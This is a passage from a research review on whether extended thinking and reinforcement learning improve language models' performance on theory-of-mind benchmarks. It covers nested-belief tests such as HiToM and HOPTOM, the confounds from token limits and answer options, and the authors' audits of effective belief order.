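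Whether this happened is unclear. The researchers don't state how they scored unfinished answers, and a caption describes the Qwen3 baselines as having no token limit, which conflicts with the stated setup. They also sorted wrong answers by hand into five types, such as losing track of who was in the room or answering for the wrong person, and none of the types is an unfinished answer. They would probably have noticed if a large share of the responses had stopped mid-sentence, unless they had set those responses aside before sorting. The token limit is therefore still a possible confound.

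Experiments on mathematics show how large the effect can be. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, ran Qwen models with thinking on and off under the same limits on total output. On grade-school problems with a 512-token limit, Qwen3-8B scored 93.1% with thinking off and 56.9% with it on. Only 37.4% of the thinking responses finished within the limit, but 99.0% of those were right, against 31.8% of the ones that the limit cut off. The overall score is just the weighted average of the two groups:

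accuracy = F × (accuracy when finished) + (1 − F) × (accuracy when cut off),

where F is the share of responses that finish. Here that gives 0.374 × 0.990 + 0.626 × 0.318 = 0.569. The model reasoned very well and ran out of room. By 2,048 tokens the two modes were level on these easy problems, but on competition mathematics thinking still lost at that limit, by 54.8% to 68.4%.

The same formula gives the share of unfinished answers needed to produce the HiToM results. Suppose R1 would have matched V3 on every question it finished, and that an unfinished answer counts as wrong. R1 would then have to leave 21% of HiToM's questions unfinished to explain its overall deficit, and only 4% of ToMATO's, both of which are plausible. The fourth-order deficit would require 68%, which is high, although R1's long wrong answers are concentrated at the highest orders. In the pepper story, guessing among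 the three containers that held the pepper would be right a third of the time, but R1 scored only 19.6% on fourth-order questions. Unfinished answers could explain a score that low, but so could a consistent mistake, such as always naming the real location.

The interventions can't distinguish the two explanations, because each makes the model stop and answer, which would help both a model that was talking itself out of the right answer and one that was about to run out of tokens. In mathematics, Nie and colleagues found that leaving room for the answer helped. Accuracy on competition problems was 74.0% when the answer had its own allowance after up to 4,096 tokens of thinking, against 71.0% when the thinking and the answer shared 4,096 tokens. Leaving room for the answer may also explain why Qwen3-32B did best on HiToM with a thinking limit of 2,000 tokens. If the baseline really had a cap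 of 2,048, that limit removed almost no thinking and mainly guaranteed an answer.

Several findings hold even if the limit did cut answers off. Thinking still helps on ToMBench and on first-order HiToM questions, since the limit could only have made those gains smaller. A short prompted chain of thought still helps too. ToMATO still shows no sign that thinking helps much, as Qwen3-32B scored 72.8% with a 1,000-token thinking limit and 73.2% with thinking off. But if answers were cut off, it becomes doubtful that thinking does harm. A few unfinished answers could explain the small losses on ToMATO, and the large losses on nested beliefs are the results the limit is most likely to have affected.

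The fall in o3's score is harder to explain away. If the cap applied to o3's hidden reasoning, higher effort would have left more answers unfinished. If it did not, the fall is the study's best evidence that more thinking does harm. OpenAI doesn't disclose o3's reasoning, so the researchers could not check how much longer it became at higher effort. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that in two other reasoning models the effort setting acted more like an upper limit, changing the length of the reasoning only modestly, and hardly at all in arithmetic. The 14.5-point drop between effort settings is a real difference in behavior, but it doesn't measure the effect of each extra thousand tokens.

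### Removing the answer options

The study's other explanation for the losses is the test's multiple-choice format. Given a list of options, the reasoning models often looked for something to say in favor of each one instead of working forward from the story, which the researchers call option matching. To test this explanation, they removed the 15 options from HiToM and asked for the location directly. R1's score rose from 54.9% to 69.1%. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 48.1% to 62.9% with thinking on, but fell from 55.7% to 51.0% with thinking off.

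Thinking lowered Qwen3-8B's HiToM score by almost 8 points when the questions included answer options, but raised it by 12 points when they didn't, with the same weights and stories. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that mathematical habits of reasoning are bad for handling nested beliefs in general.

The reason the options hurt performance is less certain. A model that considers 15 containers one by one writes more, so removing the list may also have kept more responses within the output limit. Comparing response lengths with and without the options would help to separate this effect from any other harm the options do. The version without options is more relevant to what a model can do outside a test, where an agent isn't given a list of 15 things its operator might believe.

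Think-to-Match, a second intervention based on this finding, hides the options while the model thinks and shows them only when it has to answer. It improved scores on HiToM but not on ToMATO or ToMBench. One ToMBench question asks why Xiao Hong smiles at Xiao Fang. A model thinking without the options decided that the smile might mean they agreed to go to the park, which was not among the choices. A model can find the one answer to "Where is the pepper?" unaided, but a smile has dozens of reasonable explanations, and the model can see from the list which ones the test's author had in mind. ToMATO and ToMBench therefore partly measure how well a model picks the best of four interpretations, which is a different task from coming up with one.

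### Claude with and without thinking

De Haan and colleagues used fewer questions but examined each answer more closely. They tested several reasoning models, and Claude was the only one whose thinking they could turn off completely. Claude answered every question about the Sally–Anne stories correctly with thinking on and off. The researchers also used three other tests. Strange Stories covers seven kinds of indirect speech and behavior, including white lies, sarcasm and double bluffs. Imposing Memory asks true-or-false questions about the facts of a long story and what its characters think about each other. For the last test, the researchers wrote new stories based on the principles of Ullman's *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), so that no model could have seen them in training.

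| Claude's average score (%) | Thinking on | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| Sally–Anne, first and second order | 100 | 100 |
| Strange Stories | 95 | 95 |
| Imposing Memory | 100 | 92 |
| Altered stories | 71 | 50 |

Thinking made no overall difference where the stories were straightforward. In one of the Strange Stories, a boy cleaning the kitchen spills flour everywhere, and his father walks in and remarks on how clean it is. With thinking on, Claude considered sarcasm but concluded that the father hadn't yet noticed the mess, while with thinking off it answered that he was being sarcastic and got full marks. On Imposing Memory, some of the advantage of thinking came from factual questions, so part of it was better recall of the story.

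The altered stories produced the largest gap. In one, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it, writes "nike shoes" on the label and then reads it. With thinking off, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes, and explained that the label would override his memory. When the researchers asked why, it changed its answer to toys. Models earned half marks for correcting themselves like this, and Claude without thinking did so often. Claude without thinking earned at least half marks on every question that Claude with thinking answered perfectly.

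This is the main reason de Haan and colleagues conclude that thinking makes models more robust but doesn't give them a new kind of reasoning. The model already had the knowledge it needed to answer correctly, and thinking made it more likely to use that knowledge on the first try. They also note that thinking helped most on stories designed to distract, and that in earlier work, simply prompting a model to take a character's perspective improved scores. Their remaining argument is the pass@k argument from mathematics, which they recommend testing on belief questions.

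The half marks also fit the ability view, though. With thinking off, Claude answered before explaining, so the explanation could not improve the answer. The follow-up question let it try again with some reasoning already written down, and also hinted that something was wrong ("You're right to question this!", Claude replied). Claude failed when it had to answer at once and succeeded when it had room to write, as an advocate of that view would expect. The altered stories also come to only 14 questions, on which the two modes scored 10 and 7 points. And Claude with thinking off is not the base model from which it was trained, so the comparison shows what thinking adds to a finished model, but not what reinforcement learning added.

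### Assuming that somebody is mistaken

Almost every model did badly on two of the altered stories. In one, Adu puts a flower on top of a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. When Adu comes back into the room, the flower is in plain view, so the scoring key has him going to the suitcase. In its reasoning, Claude called the story a classic false-belief task, and it answered that he would go to the chest. Claude scored zero on both stories, with thinking on or off, and of the other models only GPT-5 got at least half marks on either. De Haan and colleagues suggest that the difference from the classic task is obvious only to someone who can picture the room. The key is debatable, since the story doesn't mention Adu looking around before he decides where to search, and it would be useful to know how people answer. Still, the reasoning trace shows that Claude recognized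 a familiar plot and based its answer on it.

More thinking can strengthen this habit. De Haan and colleagues reprint 2025 results by Hyunwoo Kim and other researchers on ParaphrasedToMi, a reworded set of Sally–Anne-style stories. It includes both false-belief questions and true-belief questions, in which the character's belief is correct. Kim's team tested OpenAI's o3-mini at three effort settings.

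| o3-mini's accuracy (%) | False-belief questions | True-belief questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low effort | 62.5 | 65.5 | 64.0 |
| Medium effort | 90.5 | 38.5 | 64.5 |
| High effort | 99.5 | 28.5 | 64.0 |

A test with only false-belief questions would have shown a 37-point gain from thinking, but the average score did not change. With more effort, the model more often concluded that the character was mistaken, whether or not this was true. By contrast, the larger o1's true-belief score rose from 37.0% at low effort to 49.0% at high effort, while its false-belief score stayed above 95%. But o1 still did far worse on true beliefs than GPT-4o, which scored 80.5% on them and 38.5% on false beliefs.

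Elsewhere in the same results, more effort helped or made little difference. On FANToM, where a model scores only if it correctly answers every question of a given type about a conversation, o1 rose from 28.3% at low effort to 37.9% at high effort on the strictest measure, while GPT-4o scored 11.1%. De Haan and colleagues take this as further support for robustness, since robustness should help most on a test that demands consistency. But o3-mini never scored above 1.9% on that measure, and an early version of the reasoning model QwQ scored zero, so reasoning training does not guarantee such consistency.

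Prompted chain of thought has a similarly uneven record. Nickel, Schrewe and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Theory of Mind*, wrote 1,088 questions based on seven false-belief scenarios and ten ways of altering them. Six open models from 2023 and 2024, none of them trained to reason, answered either directly or after stating what the character believed at the end of every sentence. These are the average scores on the false-belief questions, with seven of the ten alterations:

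| Story | Direct answer (%) | Chain of thought (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 67.2 | 89.6 |
| A known trickster gives the information | 36.1 | 61.1 |
| Irrelevant details added | 66.7 | 78.6 |
| Transparent container | 38.9 | 43.5 |
| Character cannot read the label | 35.4 | 27.1 |
| Object "on" the container, not "in" it | 32.9 | 24.2 |
| Object changes by itself | 55.7 | 43.6 |
| Belief follows from someone's known tastes | 37.6 | 25.5 |

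Across all the stories, chain of thought raised accuracy only from 49.9% to 53.8%, and it lowered accuracy on four of the ten alterations. In one alteration, an object changes by itself, such as a green mango that ripens and turns red when Charlie doesn't know that mangoes do this. Nickel and colleagues suggest that a crucial detail from early in the story, such as the fact that a character cannot read, loses its influence as the model writes more steps. They also saw accuracy fall on many control questions, including those about where the object really is. This resembles o3-mini's trouble with true beliefs, and may happen because a model that is tracking someone's false belief also applies it to questions that aren't about that belief.

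The losses are uncertain. No model answered more than 14 false-belief questions of any one kind, so a single question could shift its score by seven points or more. All the losses in the table were among the weaker models. Llama 3 70B, which had the highest overall score of the six, gained accuracy on six of the ten alterations when it used a chain of thought and lost accuracy on none. Writing out beliefs sentence by sentence may help a model that can do it correctly and mislead one that can't.

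Nickel and colleagues checked whether the models' reasoning steps were correct as well as their answers. Correct steps and correct answers were correlated in all six models, with coefficients between 0.31 and 0.58, and in five of the six a chain of thought produced substantial gains only when its steps were correct. They conclude that the models mostly rely on what they write. But an easy story would also make both the steps and the answer more likely to be correct, so the correlation alone doesn't show that the steps caused the answers.

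### Newer models and larger budgets

The models in these studies are now old, and a repeat of the HiToM comparison would need current models, generous output limits and a separate count of unfinished answers. Some later work on related questions has such a design. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) examines how reasoning models interpret "some" and "or". A person who hears that some of the guests have left usually infers that the speaker meant some are still there. The researchers let the models think without a cap, and also made them think past the point where they would have stopped. Because turning thinking on or changing an effort setting also alters the prompt, they draw conclusions about the amount of thinking only from changes in the token budget. By that standard, o3's drop on HiToM shows a difference between settings and can't be attributed to the length of thinking alone. The researchers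 report that thinking makes the models interpret "some" and "or" more literally, so it can move a model further from what a speaker meant even when it isn't cut short.

*LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) separates the two effects more clearly. It tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 on everyday problems with an unstated practical constraint, and on versions with the constraint removed. Turning thinking on made all four models apply the constraint even where it had been removed, and their accuracy on those versions fell to 22% or less. Raising the thinking budget from 256 to 16,384 tokens then made almost no difference. The problems don't involve anyone's beliefs, but the result resembles the flower on the suitcase more than slow thinking collapse, because the models fixed on a pattern as soon as they began to think rather than after thinking for a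 long time.

Current models can answer nearly every HiToM question correctly when given a procedure for reasoning. *Mind the Perspective* (2026) describes a method that builds up each character's point of view in turn, one inside another, before answering. On 400 HiToM questions, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 scored 100% with it, Gemma-4 99.5% and Gemini-3 98.5%, and no model fell below 97.5% at any order. The collapse at fourth order was therefore not a fixed limit of language models. Because the models were given the procedure, these scores don't show how often a model would find it by thinking freely. They suggest that the kind of steps a model writes matters more than the number of steps. With scores this high, HiToM can measure almost no further benefit from thinking, and, as in the pepper story, a model could have answered some questions correctly without following every layer.

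## Nested beliefs when shortcuts are removed

A fourth-order question names four people, each thinking about the next, but the story doesn't always give those people different beliefs. *Beyond Belief Nesting*, by researchers at Tsinghua University and the University of California, Irvine, gives a way to count how many events in a story a question depends on. By this count, HiToM contains almost no true fourth-order questions. On new questions that depend on four or five separate events, four leading models mostly fail when they answer directly but do much better with extended thinking.

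### Counting events

The question "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" contains shorter chains: what Amy thinks, what Amy thinks Ben thinks, and what Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks. Each of these, like the full chain, has a latest event that settles it. An event settles what Amy thinks if it changes her own belief. It settles what Amy thinks Ben thinks if Amy knew of it and believed that Ben did too, and so on down the chain. The effective order, r, is the number of distinct events among these:

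r = |{s₁, s₂, …, sₖ}|,

where k is the number of people in the chain and sⱼ is the latest event that settles the chain formed by the first j of them. The value of r can't exceed k, and a question has full effective order when the two are equal.

In one story, all four friends are in the kitchen when Amy moves the cake from the table to the fridge, and everyone can see that everyone else is watching. That single move determines all four chains, so r = 1. The answer is the fridge, which is also where the cake really is.

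In another story, the same four friends start in the kitchen. Dan puts the cake in the fridge and leaves. Carol moves it to the cupboard while Amy and Ben watch, and then she leaves. Ben moves it to the oven while Amy watches, and then he leaves. Amy moves it to the pantry, and Dan sees this through the window without anyone noticing him.

| Chain | Latest event that settles it | Place |
|---|---|---|
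| Amy | Amy's move | Pantry |
| Amy, Ben | Ben's move | Oven |
| Amy, Ben, Carol | Carol's move | Cupboard |
| Amy, Ben, Carol, Dan | Dan's move | Fridge |

Here r = 4, and the answer is again the fridge. Dan's glimpse through the window changes neither r nor the answer, because Amy doesn't know about it, but it blocks a shortcut. Without the glimpse, Dan would still think the cake was in the fridge, and someone who ignored Amy, Ben and Carol would get the right answer by accident. Full effective order doesn't rule out such coincidences, so researchers have to check for them separately.

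### What the older benchmarks tested

The researchers applied this count to the highest-order questions in HiToM and in two other sets of computer-generated stories, ToMi and ExploreToM. They worked from the action logs of the programs that generated the stories.

| Benchmark | Questions | Order | Mean effective order | Full effective order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 1,998 | 2 | 1.36 | 36.2% |
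| ExploreToM | 3,298 | 2 | 1.07 | 6.6% |
| HiToM | 120 | 4 | 2.07 | 2.5% |

Only three of HiToM's 120 fourth-order questions need four distinct events, and 89 need just one or two. In one story, the third-order question is where Lucas thinks Lily thinks Jacob thinks the green pepper is. Lucas stayed in the bathroom a minute longer than Lily, but nothing moved in that minute, so the same event determines both his belief and his belief about hers. The question therefore has an effective order of two.

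Such gaps account for a third of HiToM's missing layers. In just over half of the cases, the added person witnessed the same event as someone already in the chain. In the rest, one statement in the story determines several layers at once. This happens because He, Wu and colleagues (2023) generated the stories in *HI-TOM* with a script that randomly chose whether each character moved the object and which characters each question named. The script does not require the layers to depend on different events.

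At fourth order, 85% of the right answers also match either the answer for a shorter chain of beliefs or the object's real location, up from 67% at second order. No single shortcut would get all of these right, because the shallower belief that matches varies from question to question. But a model that skips some layers still has a good chance of naming the right container.

HiToM also has inconsistent labels. The dataset contains each question twice, once with a prompt for a bare answer and once with a prompt for step-by-step reasoning. For 138 of the 600 questions, the two copies have different official answers. Of these, 35 are second-order questions, 48 are third-order and 55 are fourth-order. A model that gives the same answer to both copies of such a question must get at least one wrong. If a study scores both copies, a model that always answers them the same way can therefore reach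 at most 85% at second order, 80% at third and 77% at fourth.

These findings weaken several conclusions that researchers have drawn from HiToM:

- **Accuracy falls with depth.** He and colleagues found that GPT-4's accuracy went from near perfect to near zero as the order rose. They used a strict measure that also required right answers to all the lower-order questions about the same story, so the score could only fall. The label conflicts add to the decline.
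- **Chain of thought hardly helps.** In the same experiments, asking GPT-4 for step-by-step reasoning raised its ordinary accuracy only from 58.1% to 59.9%. If the team scored with the labels it released, the two conditions had different right answers on 23% of the questions.
- **Thinking hurts at high orders.** *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* appears to have scored both copies, since its results imply 240 fourth-order questions. The conflicts don't favor either side. But on 55 of the 120 underlying questions, a consistent model gets one of the two copies right whichever official answer it gives, so those questions can't show which model followed the story better. The audit also makes it more plausible that DeepSeek-V3 owed its high fourth-order score to shortcuts.

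In *Mind the Perspective*, the newer GPT-5.4 scored 60% on second-order questions, 69% on third-order and 71% on fourth-order with prompted chain of thought. As with DeepSeek-V3, the lack of a drop at higher orders suggests shortcuts, which become more common as the order rises.

The audit also covers *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2024), which reported that GPT-4, an older model, matched people on tasks up to "order six". That count includes the respondent and every mental-state verb, so its two highest levels correspond to third- and fourth-order statements. An annotation done partly by a language model put the mean effective order at the top level at 2.0. For 10 of the 21 true statements with at least three layers, the story states the nested belief outright, so a reader only has to find the sentence.

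### Questions that need every layer

The researchers built a better test, called HOPTOM, by deciding who would see what before they wrote any stories. They designed ten basic situations involving lies, secret observation, inattention, misunderstanding and news that arrives late. Each situation has ten variants with different names and objects, and each variant is written as both a narrative and a dialogue. Every text has five certified questions, one at each order from one to five, all with full effective order, and four control questions that have missing layers or answers that match a shallower belief. In total, there are 1,000 certified questions and 800 controls. The models answer in their own words instead of choosing from a list.

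The team tested GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in September 2026. The results are averages on certified questions. Results with thinking are available only for the two highest orders.

| Mean accuracy (%) | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 73.5 | 44.6 | 43.6 | 20.0 | 21.9 |
| Prompted chain of thought | 90.3 | 62.0 | 49.8 | 39.3 | 34.8 |
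| Thinking enabled | | | | 60.5 | 57.9 |

The direct score at fourth order is barely better than chance. A multiple-choice version of the test gives each question six options, with the five wrong answers drawn from possibilities the story mentions, so random guessing would score about 17%. Thinking tripled the direct score and beat prompted chain of thought by more than 20 points. This is the clearest benefit from thinking on nested beliefs so far, and it goes against the non-transfer view's prediction that long thinking fails more often as depth grows.

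It is harder to tell whether the benefit increases with depth, as the ability view predicts. The gain from prompted chain of thought was 17 points at first order, 17 at second, 6 at third, 19 at fourth and 13 at fifth, with no steady trend. These scores also don't distinguish the ability view from the reliability view, because they don't measure what the models could do in many attempts with thinking off.

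HOPTOM has only ten underlying situations, so the 200 questions at each order are far from independent. In every certified question, the deciding events come earlier in the story as the chain of beliefs gets longer. The fifth-order answer therefore tends to come from one of the earliest events, and a model that just names an early location may be right. The researchers suggest this is why two of the models did slightly better at fifth order than at fourth.

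A model can still answer some certified questions correctly by accident, which Dan's glimpse through the window prevented in the earlier example. On certified questions above first order, two open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, scored 64% and 56% when the answer matched the object's real state, a shallower belief, or what the first or last person named believed. Otherwise, both scored 10%. The thinking runs lack this breakdown, so the 60.5% isn't necessarily the share of questions on which a model followed all four layers.

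Much of HOPTOM's difficulty must come from its situations, in which people mishear, look away or watch in secret, and not just from the missing shortcuts. Even on first-order questions, Claude Opus 5.5 got only 69.5% right when answering directly, although an earlier Claude had a perfect score on the Sally–Anne stories with thinking off. The four models averaged about 40% on the narrative controls, which do leave shortcuts open, compared with 32% on certified questions of the same orders across both formats.

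### What counted as a direct answer

The appendix of *Beyond Belief Nesting* states that the main runs "do not request extended thinking", which is not the same as switching it off. DeepSeek's developer documentation page *Thinking Mode* lists thinking as on by default and set to high effort. Gemini 3 Flash also defaults to high effort, according to *Mind the Perspective*. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-5.6 Sol* gives medium as the default for that model, the predecessor of GPT-6 Sol.

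Some of the results suggest which models were answering directly. The team's own method makes one call to the model per story, which took Gemini 4 seconds and GPT-6 Sol 217 seconds. Gemini can hardly have been thinking at length in that time. GPT-6 Sol also had by far the best direct scores, and prompted chain of thought improved its accuracy on the narratives by less than 3 points, compared with 24 for Claude and 26 for Gemini. A slow server could explain the delay, but together these results suggest that GPT-6 Sol was already thinking in the "direct" runs. If so, the average understates how much thinking helps. It is unclear whether DeepSeek-V4-Pro was also thinking, because its low direct scores suggest that thinking was off, whatever the default.

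The conditions also didn't all use the same questions. The direct scores cover both narratives and dialogues, while the chain-of-thought scores cover only the 500 certified questions about narratives. This makes little difference, because the four models averaged 39.7% on those 500 questions when answering directly, against 40.7% on all 1,000. On the same 500 questions, chain of thought raised accuracy from 39.7% to 55.2%. The appendix doesn't specify which questions the thinking runs used, but a difference between narratives and dialogues could hardly produce a 40-point gain.

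The multiple-choice version gives a bigger reason for caution about the direct scores. When given seven options, including "I don't know", Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 35.2% to 89.2% on the certified questions about narratives, far above the 59.6% it reached with chain of thought and no options. GPT-6 Sol stayed at about 55%, Gemini gained 11 points and DeepSeek lost one.

Elimination alone probably doesn't explain Claude's jump, because the wrong options can include the real location and the answers to shallower chains. The list of options may have prompted Claude to reason where it would otherwise have answered immediately, or its free answers may often have taken a form that the grading missed. Either way, 35.2% underestimates what Claude could do with those stories. The effect is the opposite of the one on HiToM, where DeepSeek-R1 improved when the researchers removed the options.

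### People on the same questions

Twenty adults from an online survey panel in China answered the questions for three of the stories, giving 60 answers at each order. They got 58% of the certified questions right at first order, 32% at second, 58% at third, 7% (four answers) at fourth and 12% at fifth.

These participants could not reread the story while answering, whereas a language model has the full text throughout. They had to remember who had seen what across nine questions per story, so their scores partly measure memory. Their 58% at first order also suggests this, since adults rarely fail simple false-belief questions when they can check the story. A model's score of 60% at fourth order therefore does not show that it reasons about beliefs better than people do. A fair comparison would let people reread the story and take notes, which is roughly what thinking lets a model do.

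The pilot is more useful for comparing the two kinds of question, because the handicap applied to both. People answered 42% of the fourth-order controls correctly but 7% of the fourth-order certified questions. At second order, the figures were 77% and 32%. People seem to take shortcuts too, so a high human score on an older benchmark may be as inflated as a model's.

### Looking up the wrong belief

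Many wrong answers would have been correct for a question with fewer nested beliefs. This was true of 75% of Gemma's errors and 50% of Qwen's at fourth order. In the cake story, such an answer would be "oven", which is where Amy thinks Ben thinks the cake is. The five- and six-year-olds whom Arslan and colleagues tested made a similar mistake when they answered a second-order question with first-order reasoning.

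To find out where such answers come from, the researchers blocked the model from using one paragraph of the story at a time and measured how much less likely its original answer became. When that answer was right, hiding the paragraph with the deciding event lowered its log-probability by 16.7 for Gemma and 12.1 for Qwen. Even a drop of 12.1 makes the answer more than 150,000 times less likely. Hiding any one of the paragraphs that settle the shorter chains had very little effect.

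When the models gave the answer to a shorter chain, the pattern reversed. Hiding the paragraph for that shorter chain had the largest effect in 81% of Gemma's cases and 90% of Qwen's, while hiding the paragraph that should have decided the answer had almost no effect. So the models had retrieved the evidence for a different question.

This fits the ability view's explanation of why written steps help. A model that answers at once seems to go straight to one event. If it picks the wrong one, it has no later step in which to correct the error. But both models had thinking turned off, so the experiment doesn't show whether the errors that remain with thinking on have the same cause. It also doesn't prove that the models skip the intermediate beliefs, which they may work out while reading the story.

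### What thinking leaves undone

In the proposed method, HOPTRACE, a model reads the story once and turns it into a list of records. Each record lists what an event revealed, who learned of it, who knew that others had learned of it, and who only appeared to have done so. An ordinary program then answers each question by searching backward through the records for the latest event that determines the full chain of beliefs.

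| Mean accuracy (%) | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, thinking enabled | 60.5 | 57.9 |
| HOPTRACE, thinking off or not requested | 70.3 | 81.0 |
| HOPTRACE, thinking enabled | 83.2 | 85.8 |

All four models improved at both orders when HOPTRACE was added to thinking. Models using HOPTRACE without thinking also outperformed models that used thinking without HOPTRACE. With thinking enabled, faulty records lowered fourth-order scores by about 17 points, and scores fell a further 23 points when the model had to do everything itself. Thinking therefore closes only part of the gap between what a model can extract from a story and what it can conclude about nested beliefs.

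The program applies the same rule that the researchers used to define the correct answers, which gives it an advantage on their questions. When they gave it correct records for 90 of the questions, it answered all 90 correctly, as expected. With records made by the models, it scored 73.1%. On HiToM, which other researchers built, HOPTRACE had a smaller lead over prompted chain of thought, 84.9% to 73.3%.

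At least the two stronger models, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, can do the search when they are given a procedure. In one experiment without thinking, the team gave the models the search rules and had them apply the rules to the records themselves. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 did almost as well as with the program, while DeepSeek and Gemini fell to around 30%. Even when they think, the two stronger models apparently don't reliably come up with such a procedure and stick to it. This fits the reliability view better than a fixed limit on depth.

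Accuracy depends heavily on the details of the procedure. The largest loss in these experiments, 40 points, came from working back through each person's own beliefs in turn instead of searching the whole story again for every chain of beliefs. This can give the wrong answer because if Dan has secretly seen something, his own belief changes, but Amy's idea of what the others think he believes does not. The method from *Mind the Perspective*, which reached 100% on selected HiToM questions, averaged only 45.0% at fourth order and 41.3% at fifth on HOPTOM, hardly better than a prompt to reason step by step. The method relies on rules about who can observe what, which is much harder to judge in HOPTOM's stories because people overlook or misunderstand things.

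Models struggle to keep accurate track of beliefs even without deep nesting. In *OmniToM*, Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues (2026) asked models to list the relevant facts in 895 short stories and every relevant belief that each character held. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 61.6 overall on F1, a measure out of 100 that penalizes both missing and superfluous entries. It scored 78.5 on plain facts, 52.9 on first-order beliefs and 54.9 on higher-order ones. Its score therefore fell sharply between facts and first-order beliefs, but changed little with further layers of belief.

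Skill at answering questions didn't always match skill at recording characters' beliefs. Gemma-3 27B ranked second at listing beliefs but ninth at answering ordinary questions about the same stories. Other models answered every question about a story correctly but recorded that a character knew of an event that happened while that character was absent.

The scores are less certain than the pattern, because one language model wrote the reference lists and another judged the matches. Replacing the judge raised the scores by 14 to 19 points but barely changed the ranking. Bawatneh and colleagues did not compare thinking on and off either, so their results can't show how much thinking improves the records.

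## What reinforcement learning on mental-state questions teaches

Reasoning models are trained mainly on mathematics and code, so any skill they gain at answering questions about what people believe comes indirectly. Several teams have instead trained small models by rewarding correct answers to such questions. Scores on the type of question used in training have risen sharply, often by 40 points or more. Gains on other questions about minds have been much smaller, largely because of the stories the teams used for training.

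### Right answers without reasoning

In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning (RL) to train five Qwen2.5 models on 3,200 questions about computer-generated stories, drawn from HiToM's story generator and ExploreToM. None of the questions went beyond third order, which left fourth-order questions for testing. A response gained one point for using the required format and two for the right answer, and lost the same amounts for failing. The team also trained a copy of each model with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the correct answers alone, with no reasoning.

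| Parameters | Fourth-order: before / RL / SFT (%) | ToMi: before / RL / SFT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 23.8 / 85.8 / 88.2 | 29.4 / 54.3 / 77.8 |
| 1.5 billion | 25.2 / 89.3 / 86.2 | 54.1 / 75.9 / 76.3 |
| 3 billion | 27.5 / 88.2 / 92.7 | 47.8 / 80.2 / 79.6 |
| 7 billion | 28.8 / 82.8 / 94.0 | 54.7 / 74.0 / 80.9 |
| 7 billion, long-context version | 17.8 / 94.5 / 93.7 | 54.9 / 81.1 / 81.1 |

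After training, even the smallest model scored far above GPT-4o (46.2%) and DeepSeek-V3 (58.7%) on fourth-order questions. But the models with 3 billion parameters or fewer gave much shorter responses after training, which Lu and colleagues call reasoning collapse. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses became 88% shorter while its HiToM score rose from 40.7% to 79.2%. In one example, the smallest model's thinking block contains only the words "reasoning process here", copied from its instructions. The 7-billion-parameter models still wrote at length about who had left the room and when.

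Supervised fine-tuning did at least as well as reinforcement learning in most of these comparisons, although it gave the models no reasoning to imitate. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model may be able to solve these benchmarks without simulating anyone's mental states step by step. The results are too unstable to show which method is better. The long-context model scored 86% on fourth-order questions after fine-tuning on 800 examples, 65% after 1,600 and 94% after 3,200.

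Neither method of training on belief questions improved scores on grade-school mathematics. Reinforcement learning left the 7-billion-parameter model's score almost unchanged, at 91.6% compared with 92.0% before, whereas fine-tuning brought scores close to zero. Fine-tuning on bare answers may have taught the models to skip the working that arithmetic requires.

Lu and colleagues also tested whether the reasoning contained anything useful by giving it to another model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Reasoning from the long-context model raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on fourth-order questions from 30.5% to 91.8%, or to 77.3% with the concluding sentence removed. Reasoning from the 3-billion-parameter model raised it less, to 76.2% with the concluding sentence and 55.8% without it.

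The larger model's reasoning was evidently more useful, but removing the conclusion doesn't necessarily hide the answer. In Lu and colleagues' printed example, the model names the container it will choose several times before its last sentence. The quality of reasoning also didn't track accuracy very well. GPT-4.1 rated DeepSeek-V3's reasoning above the long-context model's, 0.83 to 0.72, although DeepSeek-V3's accuracy was 36 points lower.

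### Seven mixtures of training data

ToMi's stories are close relatives of HiToM's, with objects moving between containers while people come and go, so a model could improve on both by learning the same patterns. Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, looked for transfer to less similar material. They took 900 training questions each from HiToM, FANToM and ExploreToM, and trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B on every possible combination of the three. The reward for each response was

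reward = 0.1F + FC,

where F is 1 if the response has the required format and C is 1 if the answer is right, and each is otherwise 0. A correct answer in the right format therefore earned 1.1, a wrong one in the right format earned 0.1, and anything else earned nothing.

The researchers kept two tests out of training. OpenToM has longer stories, written by a language model, with questions about where people think things are and what follows from that. The FANToM list questions use the same conversations as the FANToM training questions, but the model must name everyone who knows a certain fact or could answer a certain question.

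| Trained on | HiToM | FANToM | ExploreToM | OpenToM | FANToM lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (prompted chain of thought) | 44.4 | 27.0 | 57.5 | 59.2 | 43.0 |
| HiToM | 82.9 | 18.5 | 56.9 | 59.9 | 45.8 |
| FANToM | 41.7 | 91.5 | 54.4 | 59.9 | 40.9 |
| ExploreToM | 37.1 | 14.5 | 85.1 | 60.0 | 43.2 |
| HiToM and FANToM | 71.7 | 93.0 | 59.5 | 61.8 | 44.0 |
| HiToM and ExploreToM | 81.2 | 24.0 | 83.2 | 61.2 | 45.9 |
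| FANToM and ExploreToM | 42.5 | 91.0 | 79.0 | 56.9 | 43.6 |
| All three | 81.2 | 92.0 | 81.1 | 59.4 | 41.8 |

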